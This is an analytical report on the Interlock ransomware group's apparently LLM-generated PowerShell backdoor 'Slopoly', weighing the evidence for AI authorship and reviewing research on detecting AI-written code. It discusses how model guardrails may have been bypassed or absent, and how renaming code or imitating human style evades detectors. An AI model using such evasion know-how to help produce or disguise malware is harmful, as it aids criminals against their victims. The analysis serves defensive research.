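#### Other victims and the pace of attacks

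The group's attacks on the dialysis company DaVita and one of the largest health systems in Ohio exposed the health information of millions of people, according to The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure*. In October 2025 an attack disrupted the computer network of the police department in Shelbyville, Kentucky. Interlock claimed to have stolen 208 gigabytes of data there, including recordings from police cameras, according to BlackFog's *The State of Ransomware November 2025* (2025).

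Health-ISAC still classed the group as active in its August 2026 profile. Education had the most victims of any sector, and health was among the top four. RansomLook's *Interlock*, a page on a public ransomware tracker, lists the group's latest leak-site post as dating from 31 August 2026. By then, RansomLook had counted 123 posts since the group began.

These counts allow a rough test of whether the group sped up in 2026, the year it used Slopoly. According to X-Force, Interlock claimed around 80 victims in 2025. If RansomLook's total is comparable, that leaves about 43 posts for late 2024 and the first eight months of 2026 together. Even if all 43 fell in 2026, the group would have claimed a little over five victims a month, compared with nearly seven a month in 2025.

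The leak site has so far shown no sign of a faster pace. It is a crude measure, since victims who pay quickly may never appear there, criminals can exaggerate, and the counts come from two organisations. One test of a simple backdoor would also hardly change the totals. But if AI had already made the whole group much faster, extra victims ought to appear somewhere.

### Amazon's view of the toolkit

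The most revealing investigation came from a mistake by the attackers. In March 2026 AWS published an account of how Interlock had exploited a flaw in Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center, software that companies use to control their firewalls from one place. The flaw let an attacker without a password run code with full control of the system. Cisco disclosed it on 4 March, but Interlock had been using it since 26 January as a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has released a fix.

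Amazon calculated that the group had private use of the flaw in the firewall software for 36 days. Its post also calls this "a week's head start", which doesn't match its own dates, and The Record repeated the phrase.

Amazon runs decoy servers that attract attackers and record what they do. After Cisco's announcement, Amazon's analysts searched the records for earlier uses of the flaw and found attack requests going back to January. Each request was designed to make the target upload a particular file to another server if the attack worked. The analysts uploaded the file themselves, pretending to be a hacked machine, and the attackers' system responded with commands to download a Linux program. The server that supplied the program was badly configured and also held the rest of the toolkit, sorted into separate folders for each target.

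The folders included a ransom note and the address of a negotiation site. Amazon attributed the campaign to Interlock partly because of these, and Health-ISAC lists the same Tor address for Interlock's leak site. This makes the attribution fairly secure, and more secure than one based on similar code.

One of the tools was a script that collected browser passwords, lists of documents and network details from each Windows machine, then saved the results under the machine's name on a shared drive. Another turned rented Linux servers into relays that hid where the attackers' traffic came from. It also erased the servers' logs every five minutes. A third, a backdoor, ran only in a server's memory, so a disk scan would not find it.

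The group's equivalent JavaScript and Java backdoors were there too. Amazon didn't call them InterlockRAT, but the functions it describes closely match that malware, which X-Force has also found in both languages.

Amazon doesn't explain how the group altered its files for each target. Software can make small edits like these automatically, and crypters have long disguised the same malware in different ways, so the group needn't have used AI. Amazon reported no AI-written code in the toolkit, but didn't say whether it had looked for any.

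Other investigators have since confirmed parts of this account. Amazon had found Volatility but no sign that its use was automated. Investigators use the program to examine a copy of a computer's memory, and attackers can use it to extract passwords. X-Force found Volatility on servers that Hive0163 probably ran, and Sophos saw Interlock use a version of it in an attack in March 2026. On the same servers, X-Force also found a custom Windows security policy that allowed the programs the group needed and blocked parts of Microsoft's and Sophos' security software.

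#### Working hours

Amazon's analysts also tried to work out where the attackers live. They collected timestamps from the attacks, files on the server and data embedded in the tools, then looked for the time zone in which the activity best matched an ordinary day. The best fit was UTC+3, where activity peaked between noon and 18:00, with a probable sleep gap from 00:30 to 08:30. Amazon put its confidence at 75 to 80 percent.

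The Record points out that UTC+3 covers Moscow and several Middle Eastern countries. It also covers Turkey and much of East Africa, and the estimate can't distinguish between these places. It also assumes that the attackers keep fairly normal hours, but some may work late to reach American offices during the day. If the estimate is off by an hour, the attackers' time zone could also fit much of eastern Europe in winter. The estimate is useful for comparing one set of attacks with another, but it is weak evidence of nationality and no evidence of whether a government is involved.

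### A closed group or a loose one

Health-ISAC calls Interlock a "closed group", unlike ransomware-as-a-service operations, whose developers let other criminals use their ransomware, usually for a share of the ransom. X-Force agrees that Interlock doesn't appear to be ransomware-as-a-service, but describes a looser group of shifting subclusters. The two descriptions are compatible if the group consists of several teams and doesn't accept outsiders.

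If Hive0163 is tightly run, Slopoly probably came from the developers who wrote the group's other backdoors, or at least had their approval. A single operator in a looser group could have asked a chatbot for the script and tried it on the next victim without telling anyone.

One detail of NodeSnake supports the view that Hive0163 is a loose group of affiliates. When the malware first contacts its server, it sends a "vendor ID", which X-Force thinks may identify different affiliates who use the same system. However, X-Force has found only two values, which could equally mark two campaigns by the same people. Amazon's findings slightly favor a single team, because the activity it studied followed one clear daily rhythm. But several teams in the same time zone would produce the same rhythm, and most of the evidence came from one campaign.

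Health-ISAC doesn't explain why it calls the group closed. X-Force gives more evidence, and its description also better explains how tools such as Supper move between Interlock and Rhysida attackers. But neither organisation has published evidence of who decides which tools the group uses.

### What the group's skill means for Slopoly

Slopoly is poor evidence for the common worry that AI will let people with little skill carry out attacks that used to need experts. The group behind it already had ransomware for Windows and Linux, a private crypter, and related backdoors in several programming languages. According to IBM, these included PowerShell, the language Slopoly is written in. Around the time it installed Slopoly, the group was also breaking into networks through a firewall flaw that Cisco had not yet disclosed. It may have bought the details of the flaw rather than found it, but novices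 would be unlikely to have the money or contacts to do that.

Hive0163 is skilled as a group, but the person who installed Slopoly may have had little programming skill. Ransomware groups need people who can explore a network and negotiate as well as people who can program. If an operator who couldn't write a backdoor got one from an LLM, AI did extend what that person could do. The practical gain would have been small, because the operator already had InterlockRAT, which was better. X-Force has published nothing about who that person was or how well they could program.

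In June 2026 IBM X-Force argued that AI-generated malware has made development much cheaper, so less sophisticated criminals no longer have to rely entirely on specialists. That may be true, but evidence for it would have to come from attackers who had no specialists to begin with. For a group like Hive0163, the more plausible benefit is saving time, because a developer who could have written a simple backdoor by hand might get one sooner from an LLM.

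## Code forensics: why X-Force thought an LLM wrote it

X-Force judged that an LLM wrote Slopoly based on six features of the script. IBM lists four of them as typical of AI-generated software: extensive comments, logging, error handling and accurately named variables. The other two are the unused Jitter function and a comment that calls the script a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", although the script can't change its own code.

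Each feature is evidence of LLM authorship only to the extent that it is more common in scripts by LLMs than in similar scripts by people. X-Force gave no figures for this, nor did it say how many comments the script has or compare it with malware written by people. Researchers have measured some of these features, but mostly in ordinary software and in languages other than PowerShell, so their results give only a rough idea of how much each feature should count.

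### Comments

An LLM usually writes code for someone who has asked for help, so comments that explain each step are useful. Training may also make the code wordier. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on LLM code, describes evidence that a common training method based on human feedback rewards longer answers. The review considers this a plausible cause of wordy code, though the underlying studies didn't examine code quality directly.

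Real projects show the same tendency. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,471 files that were probably AI-generated with human-written files from the same projects. The AI-generated files had a higher share of comments, but most structural differences were tiny.

Heavy commenting is more unusual in malware than in other software. In *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers*, Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino (2026) studied leaked malware source code and found that comments made up 13 percent of the lines in the median project. The medians for three groups of legitimate software were between 26 and 29 percent. Vouvoutsis and colleagues think attackers leave comments out to avoid helping analysts, or rivals who might copy the code.

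But some malware authors have always written comments. The average in the same study was 21 percent, well above the median, so a minority of projects must have had many comments. *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), which examined 456 samples from before chatbots, concluded that comments still seemed to play an important role in malware development. A criminal may also copy a well-commented script from a public website.

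The content of the comments would be more informative than their number. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) examined hard-to-read code and found that LLM code often had redundant comments, which were rare in human code, where too few comments were a more common problem. A comment such as "send the heartbeat" above a function named SendHeartbeat would therefore be a better sign of an LLM than a long note about an odd server setting. X-Force called Slopoly's comments extensive but didn't say whether they were redundant.

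The comments also offer a clue about whether an LLM wrote the script or only tidied it. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) found in experiments that LLMs asked to make code more readable consistently removed comments unless the prompt said otherwise. If a criminal had used an LLM to clean up a handwritten backdoor, the script might well have had fewer comments, so the comments fit generation from scratch slightly better. Overall, they are moderate evidence of LLM authorship, and probably the best of the four stylistic signs.

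### Logging and error handling

Logging and error handling may have a common cause. *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers train models heavily on tasks that penalize crashes and failed tests, so the models learn to wrap code in blocks that catch any error, log it and continue with a default value. The program keeps running but may hide a fault the user needed to know about.

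Experiments support the idea that LLMs take too many precautions. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on programming tasks in which the instructions or the existing code made certain safeguards unnecessary. The models added them anyway in 11.2 to 58.7 percent of runs, depending on the setup. The safeguards included repeated checks and backups as well as error handling, so these figures aren't a rate for error handling alone.

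Error handling is weak evidence that an LLM wrote Slopoly, because any backdoor needs some. Slopoly ran unattended for more than a week and would have been useless if it had stopped at the first dropped connection, which a competent programmer would have planned for. Error handling would be stronger evidence if it guarded against things that couldn't happen, but X-Force published no example of that.

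The log could equally be left over from a person's testing, and LLMs don't always log more than people. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents added 30 percent more log statements per 1,000 lines in projects where both agents and people added them, but that agents changed the logging less often than people did in 58.4 percent of the projects. A 30 percent difference is weak evidence of whether an LLM wrote a single script.

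### Variable names

LLMs tend to choose names that describe what a variable holds, but the measured difference from human code is small. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compared projects whose change records mentioned tools such as ChatGPT or Claude with projects whose records didn't. In Python, function names averaged 16.0 characters in the first group and 13.7 in the second. Names were also longer in the first group for the other five languages. A mention of ChatGPT doesn't prove that it wrote the code, and a longer name isn't necessarily more accurate.

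The sign is also getting weaker, because the more alike everyone's names look, the harder it is to tell from a name who chose it. Tamura and Tsugawa found that naming styles in new Python projects became about 20 percent more alike between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, though they couldn't show that LLMs caused this.

The accurate names in Slopoly's code add very little to the case that an LLM wrote it. PowerShell encourages descriptive names, and its own commands have names such as Get-Process and Start-Service. Slopoly's names were also still readable when the script reached a victim, which is more unusual because criminals often replace names with meaningless strings to slow down analysis. But this only suggests that nobody disguised the script, and a careless human author could have made the same omission.

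### The unused Jitter function

X-Force thinks the Jitter function may be left over from iterative development with an LLM. For example, someone could ask for a client that varies its timing, get a script with a Jitter function, and then ask the LLM to fix a fault in the main loop. The new loop might use fixed delays and leave the old function unused. A user who can't read PowerShell well, or doesn't bother to, wouldn't remove it.

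LLM code does accumulate clutter. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had AI agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In one program, the main function written by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. The model repeated almost the same code for seven options instead of writing one shared function. This is a different fault from an unused function, but both could come from adding code without revising what is already there.

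People also leave unused code behind. When Mao and colleagues ran an automated checker on both groups of code, unused values and code that never runs caused 51.0 percent of the warnings for human-written code and 44.6 percent for AI-generated code. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also found that code that never runs was the second most common type of defect in malware written in C and C++.

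Jitter is also a standard feature of C2 software, so the function could have come from a template or been part of a plan that somebody dropped. It is at most weak evidence that an LLM wrote the code.

### The "Polymorphic" comment

IBM calls this comment "another strong indicator" and writes that AI-generated software is typically labeled as more advanced than it is. The comment is probably the strongest of the six signs because it is a specific mistake, not just a matter of style.

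An LLM could easily label a script polymorphic when it isn't. If a user asks for a polymorphic client, the model may put the word in the opening comment and then write a script without the feature. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked statements that AI agents made while repairing software. About 5.5 percent of their statements about the task were wrong, compared with 13.5 percent about how the existing code worked and 14.7 percent about how a fix would work. Slopoly's comment could therefore reflect what the user asked for even though it misdescribes the script, which would make it the closest thing to a prompt that X-Force recovered.

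Still, LLMs don't always make such false claims. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 descriptions that AI agents wrote of their own code changes and found that only 1.7 percent were badly mismatched with the code. Among 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong, the most common fault, at 45.4 percent, was claiming a change that the agent hadn't made. They did not measure how often people do the same.

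Criminals who sell or share malware have a reason to exaggerate how advanced it is, and "polymorphic" is a popular selling point. The author may also have planned the feature but never written it, or may have used the word loosely in the comment to refer to a builder that varied each copy.

### Adding the signs together

Bayes' rule can combine such evidence. It starts with a prior, which is how probable it was before anyone looked at the code that an LLM wrote the script. It then uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears in LLM scripts than in human ones. The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them for PowerShell backdoors.

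Suppose the prior is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the five signs other than the "Polymorphic" comment are, taken together, 10 times as common in LLM scripts as in human-written ones. The odds then become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71 percent, which would count as "likely" on the official US scale.

Suppose an analyst instead gives each of the five weak signs a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplies them. The product is 243, so the odds become 243 to 4, a probability of about 98 percent.

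This calculation is valid only if the signs occur independently in human-written code, and they almost certainly don't. A person who writes careful comments probably also handles errors, adds logging and picks clear names. Someone who adapts a well-made template gets all four, perhaps along with a function they never use.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 backdoor scripts, LLMs wrote 200 and people wrote 800. Every LLM script has all five signs, and each sign appears in a third of the human scripts, so each sign on its own has a likelihood ratio of 3. The probability that an LLM wrote a script with all five signs then depends on how many of the human scripts also have all five.

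| How the signs occur in human scripts | Human scripts with all five, out of 800 | Chance that an LLM wrote a script with all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | About 3 | 98% |
| Often in the same scripts | 80 | 71% |
| Always in the same scripts | About 267 | 43% |

If the signs always appear together, they amount to a single sign, and the script is slightly more likely to be human.

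The prior also matters. With the same joint ratio of 10, a prior of 5 percent gives only a 34 percent probability that an LLM wrote the script, while a prior of 50 percent gives 91 percent. IBM mentions that the security team Unit 42 had seen similar use of AI in ransomware cases, which is a reason to raise the prior but not evidence about this particular script.

X-Force also chose its signs of LLM authorship after reading the code, and mentioned no evidence against it. An analyst who already suspects an LLM will tend to notice the features that fit. The "Polymorphic" comment is some further evidence, and an experienced analyst may have seen more in the full script than the report describes. "Likely" is a fair description of this evidence, but IBM's "strongly suggests" is harder to justify from the six published signs.

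### Intent, guardrails and the quality of the model

X-Force also drew conclusions about the model itself, but none of them can be more certain than the assumption that an LLM wrote the script.

IBM writes that the variable names show that the model "intended to design the script for a malicious purpose". The report doesn't list the names, but it shows a sample beacon with fields such as "bot" and "elevated". The script's opening comment contains "C2" and "persistence". Attackers use these words, but so do security testers, who write similar tools and run them with the network owner's permission. Vouvoutsis and colleagues included security projects in their comparison because malware and testing tools share tasks such as network scanning. The names may show that the model was writing a C2 client without showing that the request revealed a crime.

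The names may not have come from the model. The user could have put them in the request or supplied older code that contained them, or someone could have added them by hand afterwards. An investigator would need to see the request and the model's reply to tell which happened.

IBM also infers that any guardrails, "if present", were successfully circumvented. The model may have had none. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model and run it privately, and some of these models will answer almost any request. IBM expects most criminals to rely on self-hosted models or on free and anonymous services.

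Even if the model had guardrails, they may have allowed the request, either because they failed or because the provider deliberately permits security testing. Neither would show that the user had bypassed them. If a person added the malicious names later, the guardrails may have had nothing to detect. The script supports only the weaker conclusion that, if an LLM wrote it, no guardrail stopped that LLM from producing a working backdoor.

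Finally, X-Force inferred from the script's quality that "a less advanced model" probably wrote it. Identifying a model from its code is hard even with a short list of candidates. The classifier in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) picked the correct model out of seven 48 percent of the time. Estimating an unknown model's capability is a different task, but it depends on the same kind of clues.

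Several of the supposed signs of AI authorship are also common in code from strong models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns customers that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were among the most capable models available around the time of the attack, tend to overengineer. Its sample instruction tells the model not to add needless comments, error handling or helper functions. Luo and colleagues found that models that completed more tasks did not reliably take fewer unnecessary precautions. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) notes that inefficient code isn't exclusive to smaller or open models.

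Slopoly's missing features are better evidence of a weak model than its clutter is, but careless prompting explains them just as well. A user who asks for a script that contacts one server and runs commands may get only that, even from an excellent model, and an operator who wanted a quick test would have had no reason to ask for more. Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp of X-Force told IT Brew that the poor quality was "likely temporary", and expected both the models and attackers' prompting to improve. That leaves open whether the model or the user was at fault this time. Later edits by a person could also have made a good script worse.

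A better argument for a less advanced model is that criminals have a reason to use weaker models if the strongest commercial ones often refuse requests for malware. But a model chosen for that reason may have had few guardrails or none, so this argument, if correct, weakens the claim that someone circumvented them.

### Why compiled malware hides these signs

X-Force could look for these signs because Slopoly is a script, and anyone who has an undisguised script can read its source code. When criminals write malware in a language such as C++ or Rust, a program called a compiler translates the source code into instructions for the processor, and the criminals distribute only the result.

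Compiling Slopoly would have removed its comments, including the "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client" label, and these were the most useful signs that an LLM wrote it. Compilers also normally drop local variable names and often remove unused functions. The text of log messages usually survives because the program needs it while running, and error handling survives as a pattern of instructions.

Tools called decompilers can turn the instructions back into something like source code, but they assign new names and can't recover the comments. Vouvoutsis and colleagues used leaked source code for this reason, noting that most malware samples are compiled files that their makers have also disguised. IBM acknowledges that LLM authorship is much harder to determine in such files.

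X-Force attributed no other tool in the attack to an LLM, but the Interlock ransomware is a compiled program, so an LLM could have helped to write it without leaving these signs. For the same reason, scripts are probably overrepresented among the known cases of AI-generated malware. LLMs may also be better at writing scripts than compiled programs. Anna Pham of the security company Huntress told IT Brew in March 2026 that complex malware in Go or Rust still needed a lot of work from the attacker. But scripts would dominate the known cases even if LLMs wrote scripts and compiled programs equally well.

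An LLM may also have written a script that lacks X-Force's signs. A simple program can strip out comments and rename variables in seconds, and Li and colleagues note that malware authors sometimes change comments to avoid detection. An LLM will also leave comments out on request. In *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a collection of code for testing detectors, most of the LLM samples have no comments because the researchers told the models to omit them.

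### What would settle it

Better analysis of the same script could strengthen or weaken X-Force's judgement but is unlikely to prove it. Proof would have to come from a record of how the script was made.

The best evidence would be the conversation, with the user's prompts and a reply that contains Slopoly's code. It would show whether an LLM wrote the whole script or only part of it, whether the user mentioned a crime, and whether the model ever refused. Prompts alone would be weaker evidence, since someone can ask for a backdoor and then use a different one.

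Development files could come close to proving that an LLM wrote Slopoly. Programmers who work with AI agents often keep instruction files for them, with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and some tools save a history of each session. Earlier drafts would confirm X-Force's explanation for the leftover Jitter function if one draft used the function and the next, after a request to an LLM, did not. Amazon found much of the Interlock group's toolkit on a badly configured server, and a similar mistake could expose Slopoly's development folder.

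An AI provider might have records of the conversation that produced the code. It could search them for the unusual phrase "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". A reply from before the attack that contained both the phrase and matching code would be close to conclusive evidence that the provider's model wrote it, and the provider could also link the conversation to an account. This would work only if the provider had kept the data. Finding nothing would prove little, because a self-hosted model leaves records only on its user's own computer.

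A label inside the code would be useful but less certain. Mao and colleagues identified AI-generated code using comments in which programmers said that ChatGPT or another tool had written it, rather than style. When they checked samples of their results by hand, most but not all were correct. Malware authors have more reason to mislead than those programmers, and anyone can type such a comment.

X-Force reported none of these kinds of evidence for Slopoly, although investigators of some other AI-generated malware have had prompts or development files.

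## Controlled studies: can AI-written code be recognised?

X-Force's analysts read one script and concluded that an LLM had probably written it. The accuracy of such judgements is hard to measure because investigators seldom learn who wrote a piece of malware. Researchers therefore test detectors, programs that label code as human-written or AI-written, on code whose origin is known. Detectors often score above 95 percent on code that resembles their training examples, but many do no better than guessing on unfamiliar code.

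### The test collections

For *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a million code samples in seven programming languages. The AI-written samples came from 43 models, and the human ones from GitHub, programming contests and research projects. The team trained a detector, DroidDetect, on this collection.

Some of the supposedly human code in *Droid* may have been written with AI help. *CodeMirage* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reduced this risk by taking 10,000 human-written files from a May 2022 GitHub collection, which predates the widespread use of AI coding tools. Ten models then wrote new programs from summaries of those files.

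*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) expanded the *Droid* collection to two million samples from 77 models. SemEval Task 13, a 2026 research competition, also used data from the same researchers, so these results are less independent than they look. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pordanesh, Bukhari and colleagues) compared human solutions to about 6,000 Python tasks with ones by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Half the tasks came from open-source projects and half from programming exercises.

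Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged samples that an AI wrote, and recall (R), the share of AI-written samples that the detector flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect score is 1. A poor detector can have a misleadingly high F1. If AI wrote half the samples, a program that labels everything as AI has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Macro-F1 gives such a program a lower score because it averages the F1 for AI code with the F1 for human code.

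For a case like Slopoly, a detector's false-positive rate (the share of human code it wrongly labels as AI) matters at least as much.

| Study | Languages | Models | Score on familiar kinds of code | Human code wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orel and colleagues, *Droid* | 7 | 43 | F1 of 0.99 for DroidDetect | 2% for the larger DroidDetect; 16% to 62% for five existing detectors |
| Guo and colleagues | 10 | 10 | Varies widely by detector | Capped at 1% or 10% in separate tests |
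| Orel and colleagues, *AICD Bench* | 9 | 77 | Macro-F1 of 0.63, averaged over detectors | 23% for the best detector in a test with four possible labels |
| Pordanesh and colleagues | Python only | 3 | F1 of 0.99 for the best detector, on exercises | About 1% in the same test, calculated from its precision and recall |

When Guo and colleagues capped the false-positive rate, every detector caught far less of the AI-written code. They concluded that none was practical for uses that can tolerate few false alarms.

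### How one detector works

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, built a detector simple enough to follow by hand. They had 500,000 training samples, 91 percent of them in Python. The competition's test set included code in five languages missing from the training data.

The detector first guesses the programming language from short sequences of characters, because it has to know how that language marks comments. A parser then separates the comments from the code, and the detector calculates two numbers:

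- The comment ratio is the number of comment lines divided by the total number of lines.
- The verb ratio is the number of verbs in the comments divided by the number of words in them.

For example, a 120-line script with 30 comment lines has a comment ratio of 0.25. If 40 of the 200 words in those comments are verbs, the verb ratio is 0.20. Comments that describe each step ("create the folder", "send the result") contain many verbs, while a note such as "port 443" contains none.

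A decision tree turns the two numbers into a label by applying at most two yes-or-no tests, such as whether the comment ratio is above a cut-off. The training software selects the tests and cut-offs that best separate the human samples from the AI ones.

Extra rules catch leftovers from a chatbot's reply. One looks for a line that contains only the name of a language, such as "python", which chatbots put above a block of code and users sometimes copy by accident. Another labels a sample as AI if more than 30 percent of its lines read like ordinary prose. On the training data, the prose rule wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of human code but caught only about 10 percent of AI code.

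The team started with about 30 features, including measures of code complexity, and kept the two that worked best. Both concern comments, which supports X-Force's decision to treat extensive comments as a sign of an LLM. The complete detector reached a modest macro-F1 of 0.67 on the competition's test, but three large neural networks the team also tried did much worse. One scored 0.98 on familiar code but only 0.25 on a sample of the test data.

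### What happens when the code changes

Detectors perform worst on kinds of program they weren't trained on. In *AICD Bench*, their average macro-F1 was 0.63 when they had been trained on both the language and the kind of program. It fell to 0.42 with a new language, and to 0.20 with a new kind of program in a familiar language. Random labels would have scored about 0.46 on the whole test.

A score well below chance suggests that the detectors had learned to rely on features that misled them. Their training code came from programming puzzles, which people usually solve with few comments. Research code often has long explanations, and Orel and colleagues found that explanatory text often led detectors to label unfamiliar human code as AI. Judging Slopoly by its comments risks the same mistake, since its author may have learned to program where thorough comments are expected.

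Pordanesh and colleagues saw a similar failure in GPTSniffer, an existing detector. It scored 0.99 on programming exercises when trained on exercises from the same source, but only 0.67 when trained on open-source functions. In the second case it labelled almost everything as AI, which gave it a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.99.

Detectors do better on an unfamiliar language when it resembles one they were trained on. A version of DroidDetect trained only on C# scored 0.95 on Java, which has similar syntax, but 0.71 on Python. Guo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of ten languages and found only small differences between them. PowerShell may therefore be no harder than other languages for a detector trained on it, but none of these collections includes PowerShell code.

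Detectors can also miss code from models they weren't trained on. After training on code from GPT-4o and Gemini, GPTSniffer detected only 66 percent of Claude's code. This is a lasting problem because training data can't include code from models that don't exist yet.

Changing the names in a program may not be enough to hide that an LLM wrote it. Guo and colleagues had LLMs disguise AI-written programs by changing names and layout and rewriting some of the logic. This hurt most detectors' performance less than switching to code from a different model did. Together, the two changes lowered average F1 scores to roughly 0.65 to 0.70, about what a detector could get by labelling every program as AI-written.

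Deliberately imitating human style can evade detection better. For *Droid*, Orel and colleagues instructed some models to write like a human and trained others to produce human-like code. The commercial detector GPTZero recognised only 10 percent of the resulting programs, while DroidDetect, which had been trained on similar programs, recognised 92 percent.

Other techniques can also make detectors more robust. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, used several, including hiding the names in the code, to stop their detector from depending on superficial features. Its macro-F1 still fell from 0.993 to 0.845 on the competition's test, but it fell far less than that of Yotkova and colleagues' neural networks.

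*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of removing comments most clearly, though it compared LLMs with each other rather than with people. The researchers trained a standard language-processing network to tell which of five models had written a C program. Its accuracy was 92.65 percent with comments and 85.45 percent without them. Comments were the most useful single clue, but most of the difference between models remained in the code itself.

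Mixed authorship is probably the complication most relevant to Slopoly. *AICD Bench* includes human code that an LLM completed or rewrote. The best detector recognised only 39 percent of these samples as mixed and labelled 58 percent as entirely AI-written. If a criminal wrote Slopoly by hand and an LLM then rewrote it, a detector could easily label the whole script as AI-written.

Such mixtures are likely to be common, because generated code often needs repair. When Pordanesh and colleagues tested the three models' answers to 25 exercises, the best passed 13 and the worst 6. The models were from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But a backdoor still has to work with its author's server, so a person may well edit the generated code.

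### From coursework to malware

A teacher who suspects a student of using AI can compare the student's code with the rest of the class's solutions to the same task, and perhaps with solutions from years before ChatGPT. The teacher can also give the task to several chatbots and see what they write. *Hiding in Plain Sight* suggests that detectors do well in this situation because the test code and the training code answer the same kind of question.

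*Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which detectors struggled to separate AI programs from human ones, even in student coursework. One detector, which looked for unusual features that might reveal AI help, was much less effective when students used AI for only part of their work.

Malware analysts have no class to compare with and don't know exactly what the author was trying to write. They may also receive code that someone has deliberately made hard to read. The *Droid* and *AICD Bench* collections leave out much of this difficult material by excluding code that a parser can't read, samples with fewer than 6 or more than 300 lines, and code whose documentation isn't clearly in English.

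However, Vouvoutsis and colleagues found that malware typically has fewer comments than legitimate software. Comments may therefore be a stronger clue to AI authorship in malware, which could help X-Force's case. An analyst who reads malware every day might notice this difference in commenting, which a detector trained on coursework would miss.

Very little research covers PowerShell. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) is the study closest to Slopoly, but it tests how well LLMs can write such malware, not whether anyone can recognise it as AI-written. The text of the generated scripts often differed considerably from that of the real malware they were meant to reproduce, but the scripts still behaved as intended. *Synergistic Directed Execution and LLM-Driven Analysis for Zero-Day AI-Generated Malware Detection* (2026) used 2,500 malicious programs written by GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama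 3, including backdoors. Its detector looks for malicious code, regardless of whether a human or an AI wrote it.

No published study appears to have tested whether people or software can distinguish AI-written from human-written PowerShell malware. Such a test looks feasible. Researchers could collect PowerShell C2 clients from before 2022, have several LLMs write equivalents from summaries, as Guo and colleagues did with ordinary code, and count how often X-Force's six signs appear in each group. The measured rates would replace the invented numbers in the earlier Bayesian example.

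### Judging one short script

Some detectors need no special training. In *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), researchers asked general-purpose LLMs to label 100,000 code samples in C++, Java and Python.

In this comparison, Qwen3-32B caught only 24 percent of the AI-written code but wrongly flagged just 5 percent of the human code. Qwen3-Next-80B caught 64 percent but wrongly flagged 29 percent. Its false-positive rate was 7 percent for Java and 31 percent for Python.

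By these rates, Qwen3-32B was about 4.9 times as likely to flag an AI-written sample as a human-written one. If a script had a 20 percent chance of being LLM-written beforehand, a flag from this model would raise that to about 55 percent, the bottom of the official US range for "likely". A flag from Qwen3-Next-80B would raise it to only about 35 percent. The rates might be quite different for PowerShell malware.

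A second detector's agreement might add little, because detectors trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. *AICD Bench* reports human-written samples that every detector labelled as AI, although it found no consistent signs in them, such as verbose comments.

X-Force's analysts may well be better than these models at recognising AI-written code. They know what ordinary malware looks like, and they noticed that the "Polymorphic" comment was false. Yotkova's detector would count the words in that comment without checking whether it was true. But X-Force hasn't published how accurately its analysts classify scripts of known origin, so their error rate is unknown.

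Recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-written code are hard to find. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested a related skill by asking 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions, which state what should be true when a program runs, were correct. The programmers correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Finding mistakes is a different task from recognising who wrote the code, but the result is a reason not to treat an analyst's confidence as evidence of accuracy.

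The research is compatible with X-Force's assessment that Slopoly is likely AI-generated, but gives little support for a stronger claim. AI-written code is harder to recognise when the language is unfamiliar, the kind of program is unfamiliar, or a person has edited the code, and all three may be true of Slopoly.

### Naming the model

X-Force said it could not determine which model wrote Slopoly. Bisztray and colleagues seem to show that this should have been possible. They gave 4,000 programming tasks to eight models, which produced 32,000 C programs. Their best classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.56 percent accuracy and picked the right model out of five with 95.40 percent accuracy. It correctly identified 723 of the 800 programs by DeepSeek-V3, the model it most often confused with others.

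But the classifier chose from a short list that always included the right answer. If a sixth model had written a program, the classifier would still have named one of the five. It learned from thousands of programs by each model, and the tasks were variations on 300 templates, so the training and test programs probably had a lot in common. Bisztray and colleagues did not test other languages or code that someone had tried to disguise.

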